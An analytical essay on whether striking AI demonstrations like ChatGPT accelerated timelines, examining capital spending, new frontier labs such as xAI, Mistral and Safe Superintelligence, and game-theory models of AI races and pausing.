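An early speed-up can be a net gain or a net loss within the range that Christiano considered reasonable. He thought *v* might be well above two for government policy, because an extra day in 2023 was already worth more than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected several more doublings. With *v* at eight, a return of an eighth of a day is enough to break even. Someone who believes that safety depends on slow theoretical work, unconnected to any particular AI system, will set *v* close to one, which makes an early speed-up a loss throughout Christiano's range. Even if the speed-up breaks even in value, powerful AI still arrives half a day sooner.

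The same reasoning supports a broader defence of early investment. Christiano argued that risk would probably have gone down if humanity had spent $250 million on training GPT-4 in 2012, using more researchers and worse computers, because further scaling would have been extremely expensive and easier for governments to regulate. Others argue that much of the safety research done before large language models existed rested on wrong assumptions about what AI would be like, so getting the models earlier also started the useful work earlier. This gives researchers more time for useful work before AGI only if AGI does not also arrive earlier by the same amount.

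By 2023, however, Christiano considered further acceleration harmful on balance, though less harmful than many of his critics thought. Society had begun working seriously on AI, and he thought developers were already set to scale up distressingly fast.

### When the money buys chips

Clawback must average zero across all kinds of progress, because if everything in AI moved forward by one day, powerful AI would arrive exactly one day sooner, with no time returned later. So if clawback is positive in some areas, it must be negative in others. Christiano thought it was positive for software and AI-specific investment, and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware. A day gained through hardware would then shorten timelines by more than a day. In the last row of the table, where another half-day is lost later, the total loss is twice the original day, because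 the extra half-day counts double.

This matters because much of the recent money has gone into chips and data centres. Silicon Canals cites an estimate by the credit-research firm CreditSights that about 75% of the largest operators' 2026 capital spending would go to AI infrastructure. Suppose half of a speed-up comes from software, where each day gained returns half a day later, and half comes from hardware, where each day gained loses another half a day later. The two later effects cancel, so the whole speed-up counts as a loss, however valuable later time is.

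Buying chips affects timelines differently from expanding the industry that makes them. Christiano observed that if AI companies bought every available chip, they would get a quick boost by training bigger models the next year. The next boost would have to wait for the chip-maker TSMC to produce more, and the one after that for new factories. Buying existing chips therefore uses up an overhang, and slower progress later offsets some of the earlier speedup. New factories and better designs, by contrast, add capacity that remains available for later models.

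By 2025 the industry had used up much of the slack. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies two bottlenecks on AI chip production that year: advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory, and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to processors quickly. More money could then raise output mainly by paying for more of both. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that demand for text from AI models appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, which gives chip-makers a strong reason to expand.

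Some defenders of early releases assume that computing power gets cheaper on its own schedule, so AGI arrives when the price falls far enough and an early chatbot only gives the world a preview. This argument fails if the chatbot's success pays for more chip production, or if progress depends mostly on new ideas, since a successful product attracts people to look for them. Clawback is therefore a better defence of the spending in early 2023, when companies were still drawing on existing chips and under-used techniques, than of the later construction boom.

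### Checking the estimates against later events

Capital spending shows little sign of a sudden jump in the first two years after ChatGPT's release. If Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had kept to their 2015–2020 growth rate of 32% a year, they would have spent about $283 billion in 2024 and $373 billion in 2025. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* gives the actual totals as $251 billion and $416 billion, so spending passed the old trend only in 2025. The trend and the actual totals come from different sources, which may count leased equipment differently, and the 32% growth might not have continued without AI. Still, the pattern fits a modest effect in 2023 better than a large one.

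The companies plan to spend about $725 billion in 2026, some $234 billion above the old trend. If ChatGPT caused even a twentieth of that excess, it added about $12 billion in a single year, more than Habryka claimed. But $12 billion is less than 2% of the 2026 total, and timelines depend on the percentage increase in spending. ChatGPT's effect in dollars can therefore keep growing while the number of weeks it takes off timelines stays small.

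Habryka's worry that ChatGPT changed the race is harder to dismiss. Pichai has said that for Google "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting." If every large competitor reasons this way, spending can rise well beyond what current customers justify, and the 2023 calculation would miss most of that increase. It would still be hard to know how much of this attitude came from ChatGPT and how much from AI companies' later results.

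Capability scores are a more direct check. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' results on many tests into one number. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to only 127.3 for a later version of GPT-4 in April 2024. By December 2024, OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.3. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The research group METR separately measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, and growth in that length sped up by about 40% in October 2024.

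Progress sped up about sixteen months after ChatGPT's launch. Epoch AI associates the change with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that separate trends for reasoning and other models predicted later scores best on three of four measures. After an initial jump, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems with few attempts allowed, showed no acceleration. On the other three, progress sped up mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically.

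A technical change explains this timing better than a burst of publicity does. Money raised after ChatGPT could still have helped pay for reasoning models despite the sixteen-month delay, because companies need time to turn money into chips and chips into trained models. Whether progress sped up at all is also disputed. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that equal steps on such an index need not be equal steps in ability, and that a shared measurement flaw may explain why both indices rose faster in 2024.

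Even if we knew exactly what caused the acceleration, it would be hard to use the index to decide between Christiano and Habryka. At 8 points a year, one week of progress is worth about 0.15 points and sixteen weeks about 2.5, while Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-4 alone runs from 114.6 to 132.7. The scores can be evidence against a claim that ChatGPT immediately brought AI forward by years, but they are too imprecise to show a shift of a few weeks or months.

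Clawback should eventually show up as slower growth, and there are early signs of a limit. Epoch AI's researchers note that AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up construction further would require dramatic economic changes. Epoch's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that the capital spending of five large operators would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year, though they could go on borrowing. So far spending has sped up, growing 66% in 2025, with plans for a further rise of about 75% in 2026. The record for computing power at a single site has also been doubling every seven months since August 2024.

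## Do striking demonstrations bring new frontier developers into being?

Like extra spending, a new developer brings powerful systems closer, but it also adds one more party that must agree before the field can slow down. ChatGPT's success helped start many AI companies, but the three strongest developers of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all had large language models before ChatGPT launched. OpenAI's founders wanted to stop Google from reaching advanced AI first, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

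New developers tend to appear for one or more of three reasons. Investors who have seen AI succeed fund teams they would once have turned away. Researchers leave established laboratories and take their knowledge with them. Some founders say they must compete because the leaders are careless or too powerful. A striking demonstration affects investors most directly.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released during a lawsuit between the two. In November 2015,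 Musk urged his colleagues to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't.

OpenAI launched as a non-profit on 11 December 2015. Altman had just heard that DeepMind planned large counteroffers to the new recruits, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk guessed that the chance of DeepMind building "a deep mind" within two or three years was likely to pass 10%. He wanted OpenAI to achieve something within six to nine months that leading researchers would notice. The founders were reacting to DeepMind's talent and money more than to any particular demonstration, but they already saw demonstrations as a way to recruit.

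Musk gave a more personal account in court in April 2026. He testified that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission* reports that he called this the reason OpenAI exists. *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026) reports the reply from OpenAI's lawyer, who said Musk had wanted a for-profit company, left when he could not control it, and sued to hobble a competitor. The 2015 emails are better evidence than either side's account because Altman and Musk wrote them before they fell out. In them, both men treat Google as the organisation to beat.

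Anthropic grew out of GPT-3, a demonstration that its founders had made themselves. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reports that Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with his sister Daniela and at least nine colleagues. When Anthropic (2021) announced the $124 million, its first funding, it listed GPT-3 and "scaling laws" among the team's earlier work. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model will improve as its data, computing power and size increase. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her history of OpenAI that the group distrusted Altman's handling of the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3. They also felt they had to leave soon, because their own formulas implied that the cost of competing would keep rising.

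Few people outside the field had noticed GPT-3 by 2021, but those who had measured the trend behind it could see it clearly, and that was enough to make them hurry. Anthropic then raised another $580 million in a round led by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, according to the EA Forum's entry on the company. It had therefore raised about $700 million before ChatGPT existed.

### Who entered after ChatGPT

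Of the new developers, Musk's xAI has the clearest link to ChatGPT. Musk launched xAI in July 2023, said it was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, and hired from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Tesla, according to Fortune (2023). His quarrel with OpenAI began before ChatGPT. He had offered to lead the company, and left its board in 2018 after his colleagues refused. ChatGPT gave him a reason to return to the field and a successful rival to compete with. OpenAI's products may also have made his entry easier. When lawyers asked Musk in 2026 why xAI had used OpenAI's models in its own training, he answered that using other AIs to validate one's own was standard practice.

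Three researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023 and raised €105 million within weeks, before they had a product. Moonshot began in China the same year. Hao argues that Chinese companies and investors began funding very large models enthusiastically only after ChatGPT showed that such models could make money. DeepSeek fits this explanation less well because it did not depend on outside investors changing their minds. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, funded it and had bought thousands of Nvidia chips for AI before ChatGPT appeared.

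Inflection and Cohere both predate ChatGPT, though people sometimes list Inflection among the companies that ChatGPT inspired. Inflection's founders started it in 2022 and had raised $225 million by that spring. In 2019, a co-author of Google's original transformer paper helped found Cohere, which sells language models to businesses.

| Developer | Founded | Early funding | Before ChatGPT? | What the founders were reacting to |
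|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | $1 billion pledged | Yes | Google's lead |
| Anthropic | 2021 | $124 million | Yes | OpenAI's conduct, and the rising cost of entry |
| Inflection | 2022 | $225 million | Yes | Progress in language models |
| xAI | 2023 | about $135 million by December 2023 | No | OpenAI |
| Mistral | 2023 | €105 million | No | American dominance and closed models |
| Moonshot | 2023 | about $1 billion in 2024 | No | The promise of large models |
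| DeepSeek | 2023 | paid for by High-Flyer | No, but its parent's chips were | The pursuit of general AI |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | $1 billion | No | Commercial pressure at the leading companies |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | $2 billion | No | The closed, standard products of the leaders |
| AMI Labs | 2026 | over $1 billion | No | The limits of language models |
| Discovery Loop | 2026 | $1.2 billion | No | The chance to automate research |

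Investment in new laboratories surged more than a year after ChatGPT's release. Radical Ventures' *The rise of the neolab*, an investor's history of these start-ups, puts venture funding for model developers outside the leading group at under $1 billion a quarter until early 2024. Most people thought the leading group was already fixed, because the start-ups seemed to have too little money to compete and each cloud company had already chosen its partner.

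Funding began to rise sharply with Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded in June 2024. The company promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and raised its first $1 billion within four months without showing the public anything. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's figure of $8 billion for the company's total funding, $5 billion of it from Nvidia. Radical Ventures concedes that investors were paying for the team Sutskever had assembled and its goal.

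By then, investors could point to earlier start-ups when asked whether a new team could reach the frontier. Radical Ventures calls OpenAI and Anthropic "existence proofs". ChatGPT was part of that proof, but so were Anthropic's rise and both companies' revenue. Radical Ventures has a stake in many of these companies, so it has reason to make the bet sound sensible, but it is unlikely to have invented the dates.

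### The laboratories of 2025 and 2026

Investors and journalists call the newer companies "neolabs", meaning start-ups that put research ahead of products. The Economist counted 29 neolabs, with $23 billion between them, and Radical Ventures counts more than 40, with $40 billion. The investment firm Leonis Capital, whose report Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026) reprints, counts 119 that have raised $94.3 billion since 2024. Leonis includes robotics and scientific AI, which explains at least part of the gap. For comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT.

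Most of the founders already worked in the industry. Radical Ventures traces more than 40 of them to DeepMind, more than to the other three laboratories it ranks at the frontier combined. Humans& is a typical case. Its founders came from OpenAI, Alphabet and xAI, and CNA reports that it raised $480 million at a $4.5 billion valuation in its first round, in January 2026. Leonis found that valuing such a company is much like auctioning its researchers. Investors look at who has joined and who else wants to invest, so excitement about one round can justify a higher price in the next.

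Several founders are pursuing alternatives to the technique behind ChatGPT. Yann LeCun left Meta in November 2025, after calling large language models a "dead end" and disagreeing with Mark Zuckerberg about the future of AI. His company, AMI Labs, builds "world models", which learn to predict how a physical environment will change. It raised $1 billion (Observer, *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round*, 2026) when it was a month old and had 12 employees (DT Next, *Meta’s former AI chief’s startup valued at $3.5 bn*). ChatGPT still had some part in the company's founding, as LeCun left while Meta was reorganising to catch up with chatbot makers.

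Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports a $5 billion valuation for David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to reach superintelligence with the methods behind an earlier demonstration, DeepMind's game-playing programs. Flapping Airplanes wants to train models with far less data and computing power, which would remove the main barrier to other newcomers if it worked. The company raised $180 million in January 2026 and $1 billion later in the year, as Ámbito's *Neolabs* reported.

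Discovery Loop bears more directly on catastrophic risk because it aims to automate the cycle of hypothesis, experiment and evaluation, starting with machine-learning research itself. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, and three other Google veterans announced it on 5 August 2026. Alphabet reorganised its AI division the same day, according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026). In December, Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion from investors including Alphabet, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. The company says its AI agents have run more than 5,000 loops that improve its own models and infrastructure, but it has not published enough for outsiders to judge what those loops achieved.

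### Did people worried about safety create the race?

Critics point out that people who feared advanced AI helped to found or fund one leading developer after another. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, invested in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first funding round. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, gave OpenAI an early grant. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI because they distrusted Google, and the Amodeis founded Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI. Each new company then needed vast sums and commercial partners, which gave the next group of worried researchers a reason to leave.

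The critics add that Amodei's group did much of the work of scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 and published the scaling laws, which showed competitors where to invest. They also argue that founding a company devoted to safety made it respectable for cautious engineers to work on frontier models. Musk now accepts part of this criticism, saying in July 2026 that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had unintentionally sped up the race he hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He owns a competing company, and the judge in his lawsuit found it ironic that a man who warned of human extinction was building a company "in the exact space".

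The founders usually reply with the argument from Altman's first email, that somebody will build this technology, so it had better be somebody careful. Amodei also argued inside OpenAI that a developer with a long lead could use the time to make its models safe before releasing them. He later said Anthropic would set off a "race to the top" by making rivals match its safety commitments.

The first part of the reply is hard to reconcile with what Google did. Google had invented the transformer, and its researchers understood the potential of large language models. Yet after GPT-3, according to Hao, Google's leaders turned down Dean's proposal to pool the company's computing power and train one giant model, and Meta's leaders showed little interest in competing. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a vague goal. Somebody would probably have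 scaled up language models eventually, because the results were discoverable and researchers at several companies wanted to pursue them. But OpenAI seems to have made this happen sooner, and safety-minded researchers did some of the most important work.

The charge is weaker against Anthropic as a company. It did not release ChatGPT, and it did not cause Google's alarm in December 2022. Its main effect on the race was to add a third strong competitor, and whether its example made the other two more careful depends on their safety practices. Each founder who acts on the belief that someone else will build advanced AI anyway also makes that belief truer. In 2015 Altman could name one likely winner, while a founder making the same argument today can name several, partly because earlier founders believed it.

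### How many developers are at the frontier?

Most entrants do not last as independent competitors. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff without buying the company, in what Fortune called "the most important non-acquisition in AI". *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, on Bruce Schneier's site Schneier on Security, discusses this practice, known as the "reverse-acquihire", and mentions a reported offer by Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion but soon began to lose people. Fortune (2026) took its January departures as a sign of how hard it is for new general-purpose laboratories to compete with the leaders. In the summer Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, and reportedly returned to OpenAI to work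 on AI that improves AI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

The cost of computing is the main reason so few developers reach the frontier. Radical Ventures says computing typically takes well over half of a new AI laboratory's spending, and that guaranteed multi-year access to chips is now harder to get than money. By its figures, the established frontier laboratories have raised nearly $400 billion in total, against $15 billion for new laboratories pursuing general intelligence. Value is also concentrated. On a list of 100 leading private AI companies in Newcomer's *The AI 100*, model developers make up 9% of the names and 55% of the combined value, which comes to about $1.9 trillion. Anthropic and OpenAI rank first and second, and Thinking Machines is 21st.

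A new developer that fails can still affect the pace of AI development. It may develop a useful idea that a larger company acquires along with the staff, and it bids up salaries and competes for chips. It can also slow the leaders by hiring away their best researchers, which spreads a small group of experts across more teams. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

On a strict count, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the only three developers at the frontier in late 2026. The number has grown slowly. Before OpenAI was founded in 2015, Google with DeepMind was well ahead of everyone else. OpenAI had caught up by the time it published GPT-3 in 2020, and Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022. Meta and xAI have the money to join the leaders, but Zvi, in *AI #191*, a weekly commentary on the field, judged in October 2026 that Meta's new Muse Wonder model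 had been oversold. DeepSeek and Moonshot are the strongest evidence that a company founded after ChatGPT can get close. Fortune named them in January as young start-ups whose models could compete with those of the leading laboratories. Including Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot brings the count to seven, though where to draw the line is a matter of judgement.

An agreement to slow down is harder to reach with seven developers than with three. If each would independently accept a pause with a probability of 80%, all three would accept about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and all seven only about a fifth of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). In reality the decisions are linked, because a company is more likely to stop if its rivals do, and a government can bind every company within its borders. A fourth or fifth American developer therefore complicates a pause less than a strong Chinese one, which brings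 in a second government. The Chinese companies are also seeking more lasting funding. *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gerut, July 2026) describes China's AI leaders as rushing to sell shares to the public to pay for their contest with American models.

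## In theory, when does competition make developers less careful?

Having more developers makes a pause harder to agree on, but it doesn't necessarily make each one cut corners. Researchers have studied that question with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They model a race between two or a few developers using a few numbers, then work out what each developer would do in its own interest. In most of these models, hostility between rivals makes the race more dangerous. The effect of seeing a rival's progress varies between models, and it matters most for judging the risk from impressive demonstrations.

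### A race that the highest score wins

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the game has four steps:

1. Chance gives each team a capability, a number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
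3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

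The number µ is the gap in skill, in points, between the weakest and strongest possible teams. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which is half of that gap if µ is 2 and a tenth of it if µ is 10. A larger µ therefore makes skill matter more compared with recklessness.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. One example has two teams, with *e* = 1 and µ = 2.

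If the teams know nothing, both choose complete safety, so the risk of disaster is zero. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by 0.005. But the team already wins half the time, and an extra 0.01 chance of disaster in those cases would lower its chance of winning safely by 0.005, which cancels the gain.

If each team knows its own capability, it sets its safety level at half its capability. A team with a capability of 2 takes every precaution, and a team with a capability of 0.5 takes a quarter of them. The more capable team still wins, and the higher of two randomly drawn capabilities averages 4/3. The winner's safety level therefore averages 2/3, and the risk of disaster is 33%.

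If both teams' capabilities are known, the risk depends only on the gap between them. If the leader is 0.3 ahead, the other team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. Since it gets nothing if the leader succeeds, it will do so whenever that still leaves it some chance of success. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety level to 0.3, which gives a 70% chance of disaster. A leader who is a full point ahead can choose complete safety. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 42%.

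The same formulas give the risk of disaster for other settings:

| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Importance of skill (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |
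| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

With two teams, halving the hostility between them cuts the risk by almost half. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams. This exception disappears if teams know everyone's capability, because the top two are more likely to be close when there are more teams.

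*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result about the number of competitors in a different way. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes a disaster more likely if AGI arrives.

Knowledge of teams' strength raises the risk in almost every row of the table, which is why Armstrong and colleagues called it an information hazard. The exception is the last row, where hostility is moderate and skill matters little. There, teams that know one another's strength are safer than teams that know only their own.

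In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers knew almost nothing about how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers now know much more, thanks partly to scaling laws.

### When the stronger side can lose

Armstrong's strongest assumption is that the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and a gamble on safety is less tempting if it only slightly improves the odds. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, rebuilt the model for two rival states and added a number, *m*, for how decisive the race is. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

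e^(*m* *k*₁) / (e^(*m* *k*₁) + e^(*m* *k*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the hostility. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. As *m* grows, even a tiny lead makes victory certain, and the model turns into Armstrong's.

Decisiveness matters most when two states know they are exactly level. Cutting safety by 0.01 then raises a state's chance of winning by 0.01 × *m*/4. When both states balance that gain against the added danger, each chooses a safety level of 2/(*m* × hostility), capped at 1. The table uses a hostility of 0.9.

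| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.3 | Safety level of two states that know they are level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 71% | 0.74 |
| 6 | 86% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.11 |

Equally capable rivals who know each other's capabilities are therefore perfectly careful in an uncertain race and reckless in a decisive one. To test whether openness is safer overall, Emery-Xu and colleagues averaged over all the capabilities the two states might have. With hostility at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, private knowledge is the most dangerous condition when *m* is below about 6, and public knowledge is the most dangerous when *m* is higher.

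The order changes because the danger comes from different states in each case. When capabilities are public, it comes from close rivals. A change in decisiveness alters the odds most in a close race, so these rivals quickly become more careful as *m* falls. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from weak states that gamble without knowing how far ahead the other side is. The winner then usually has a comfortable lead, so a small fall in *m* hardly changes anyone's odds or behaviour.

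Openness can also add little risk. In the limit where the stronger side always wins, Armstrong's formulas give a risk of about 49% in both conditions at these settings. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own strength, however decisive the race is.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to persuade the Americans they were too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed the Soviets were well ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. If the Soviet Union had been honest about its numbers, the United States might not have rushed to build more.

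Sputnik, the first satellite, had the opposite effect in the same year. The Soviet Union had publicly shown a real ability, and the Americans were close behind. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he sped it up, and the first American satellite flew four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race with its neighbours.

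Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to fit the model, so the cases illustrate it but don't test it. The missile case also involves a rival that lied. A claim that outsiders cannot check can be worse than either silence or proof, and this may also apply when a company exaggerates what its unreleased models can do.

A visible gap between rivals does not always make a race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe ask when a state would use a new technology before learning to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind waits until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this line of work, a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. A desperate state may gamble on unsafe technology because it can see how far behind it is.

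Armstrong's model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser can cause one too, each side bears less of the harm from its own carelessness and takes less care. When neither state knows its capability and hostility is 0.9, giving winner and loser equal weight cuts their safety level by 45%, unless they were already more careful than necessary. This version probably fits AI better, since the companies in second and third place also run and release powerful systems.

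Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out in a plain-language summary that, despite Armstrong's prediction, leading AI laboratories were publishing their results and still investing heavily in safety. They attribute this to moderate uncertainty about the path of research. They also warn against trusting any single model too much, including their own.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is now. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that decisiveness, *m*, is difficult to measure, but they expect it to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and progress is predictable. AI progress under scaling laws fits that description. But OpenAI overtook Google and then declared its own emergency when Gemini gained ground, so a lead has not yet settled the race.

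Developers' beliefs about *m* affect their behaviour as much as its true value does. Emery-Xu and colleagues feared that hype about fast and certain progress could lead people to take risks that the facts didn't justify, and gave the excitement over language models as an example. A striking demonstration can therefore do harm by convincing rivals that the race is nearly over, even if it reveals nothing about who is ahead.

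### When rivals can answer each other

In both models so far, each side chooses its safety level once. In practice, companies make such choices repeatedly, and they can slow down or speed up when a competitor does. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models these repeated choices. It came out soon after Dario Amodei called for pacing.

Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (an all-out race). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so a year of all-out racing adds one unit. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and in institutions such as regulators, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, there is no risk of disaster. Once it is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, the yearly rate at which a disaster strikes and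 ends all future profits for both. The hazard stays the same or rises as the more capable firm gets further above the threshold.

A firm's profits grow at rate *a* as its own capability increases and shrink at a smaller rate *b* as its rival's increases. If both firms advance together, each firm's profits grow by *a* − *b* for each unit of capability.

Now suppose both firms are exactly at the safety threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant *h*. Each firm discounts future profits at a yearly rate *r*.

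- If both race, profits grow at *a* − *b* a year, but a disaster may end them. The whole stream is worth 1 / (*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*) times current yearly profits.
- If both pace themselves at speed *g*, profits grow more slowly, at *g*(*a* − *b*), with no danger. The stream is worth 1 / (*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing once the hazard *h* reaches (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), the growth the firms give up by slowing down. If *a* − *b* is 0.2 and *g* is 0.5, they give up 10% growth a year, so the cutoff is a hazard of 0.1 a year, or about a 9.5% chance of disaster in a given year. If the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, the same cutoff applies to the effective hazard, which is the constant rate that would make racing worth the same amount.

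Fudenberg and Koh find a second cutoff at (1 − *g*)*a*. Between the two cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but racing is also an equilibrium. A firm that slows down alone loses ground to its rival, so it gives up the full rate *a*. In one of their examples, a leader that slows down for a rival that never reciprocates earns only about 1.5% less than by racing at once, but that is enough to make it race. Above the second cutoff, the danger is so great that a firm would rather slow down even if its rival always races, so all-out racing by both is no longer an equilibrium.

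The firms can sustain the better outcome with a threat. Each keeps pace as long as it sees the other doing so, and races from then on if the other breaks away. This works only if each firm notices a breakaway soon enough.

Suppose a rival can see a firm's internal model only when the firm deploys it, after a lag of *L* years. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead and the extra profits until a disaster occurs. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more profitable. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to illustrative values of *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.3, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.25. With these values, joint pacing is worth 6.7 times current yearly profits.

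| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Value of joint racing | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.0 | Pacing never holds |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | No lag at all |
| 0.11 | 6.3 | About 5 months |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | About 2.4 years |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | About 5.9 years |
| 0.25 | 3.3 | Any lag |

Nobody knows the true values for AI, so the pattern is more informative than the specific months and years. Hidden progress does the most harm when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside the company. This narrows the gap between a firm's internal progress and what its rivals know about, even if the public never sees the model.

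Transparency can't help when the hazard is too low to make the firms prefer pacing. In the first row, a hazard of 0.05 a year adds up to a 39% chance of disaster within ten years, yet both firms prefer to race. They count only their own lost profits, so they tolerate dangers that most people would not. If they also cared about harm to others, pacing would be easier to sustain.

Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. At *g* = 0.8, the first cutoff falls from 0.1 to 0.04. Firms that put more weight on the future also find pacing more attractive if the hazard grows as they pull ahead.

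The outcome also depends on when the firms begin. A model already above the threshold remains dangerous during a pause. At *g* = 0.5, two firms one unit above the threshold would have to stop for two years before safety caught up. If they are too far above it, they would lose more by waiting than they would gain, so they keep racing.

### A shared catastrophe that deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a disaster that ruins everyone would not make everyone careful, however large the disaster. He considers two players, such as the United States and China, each deciding whether to be the first to deploy AGI.

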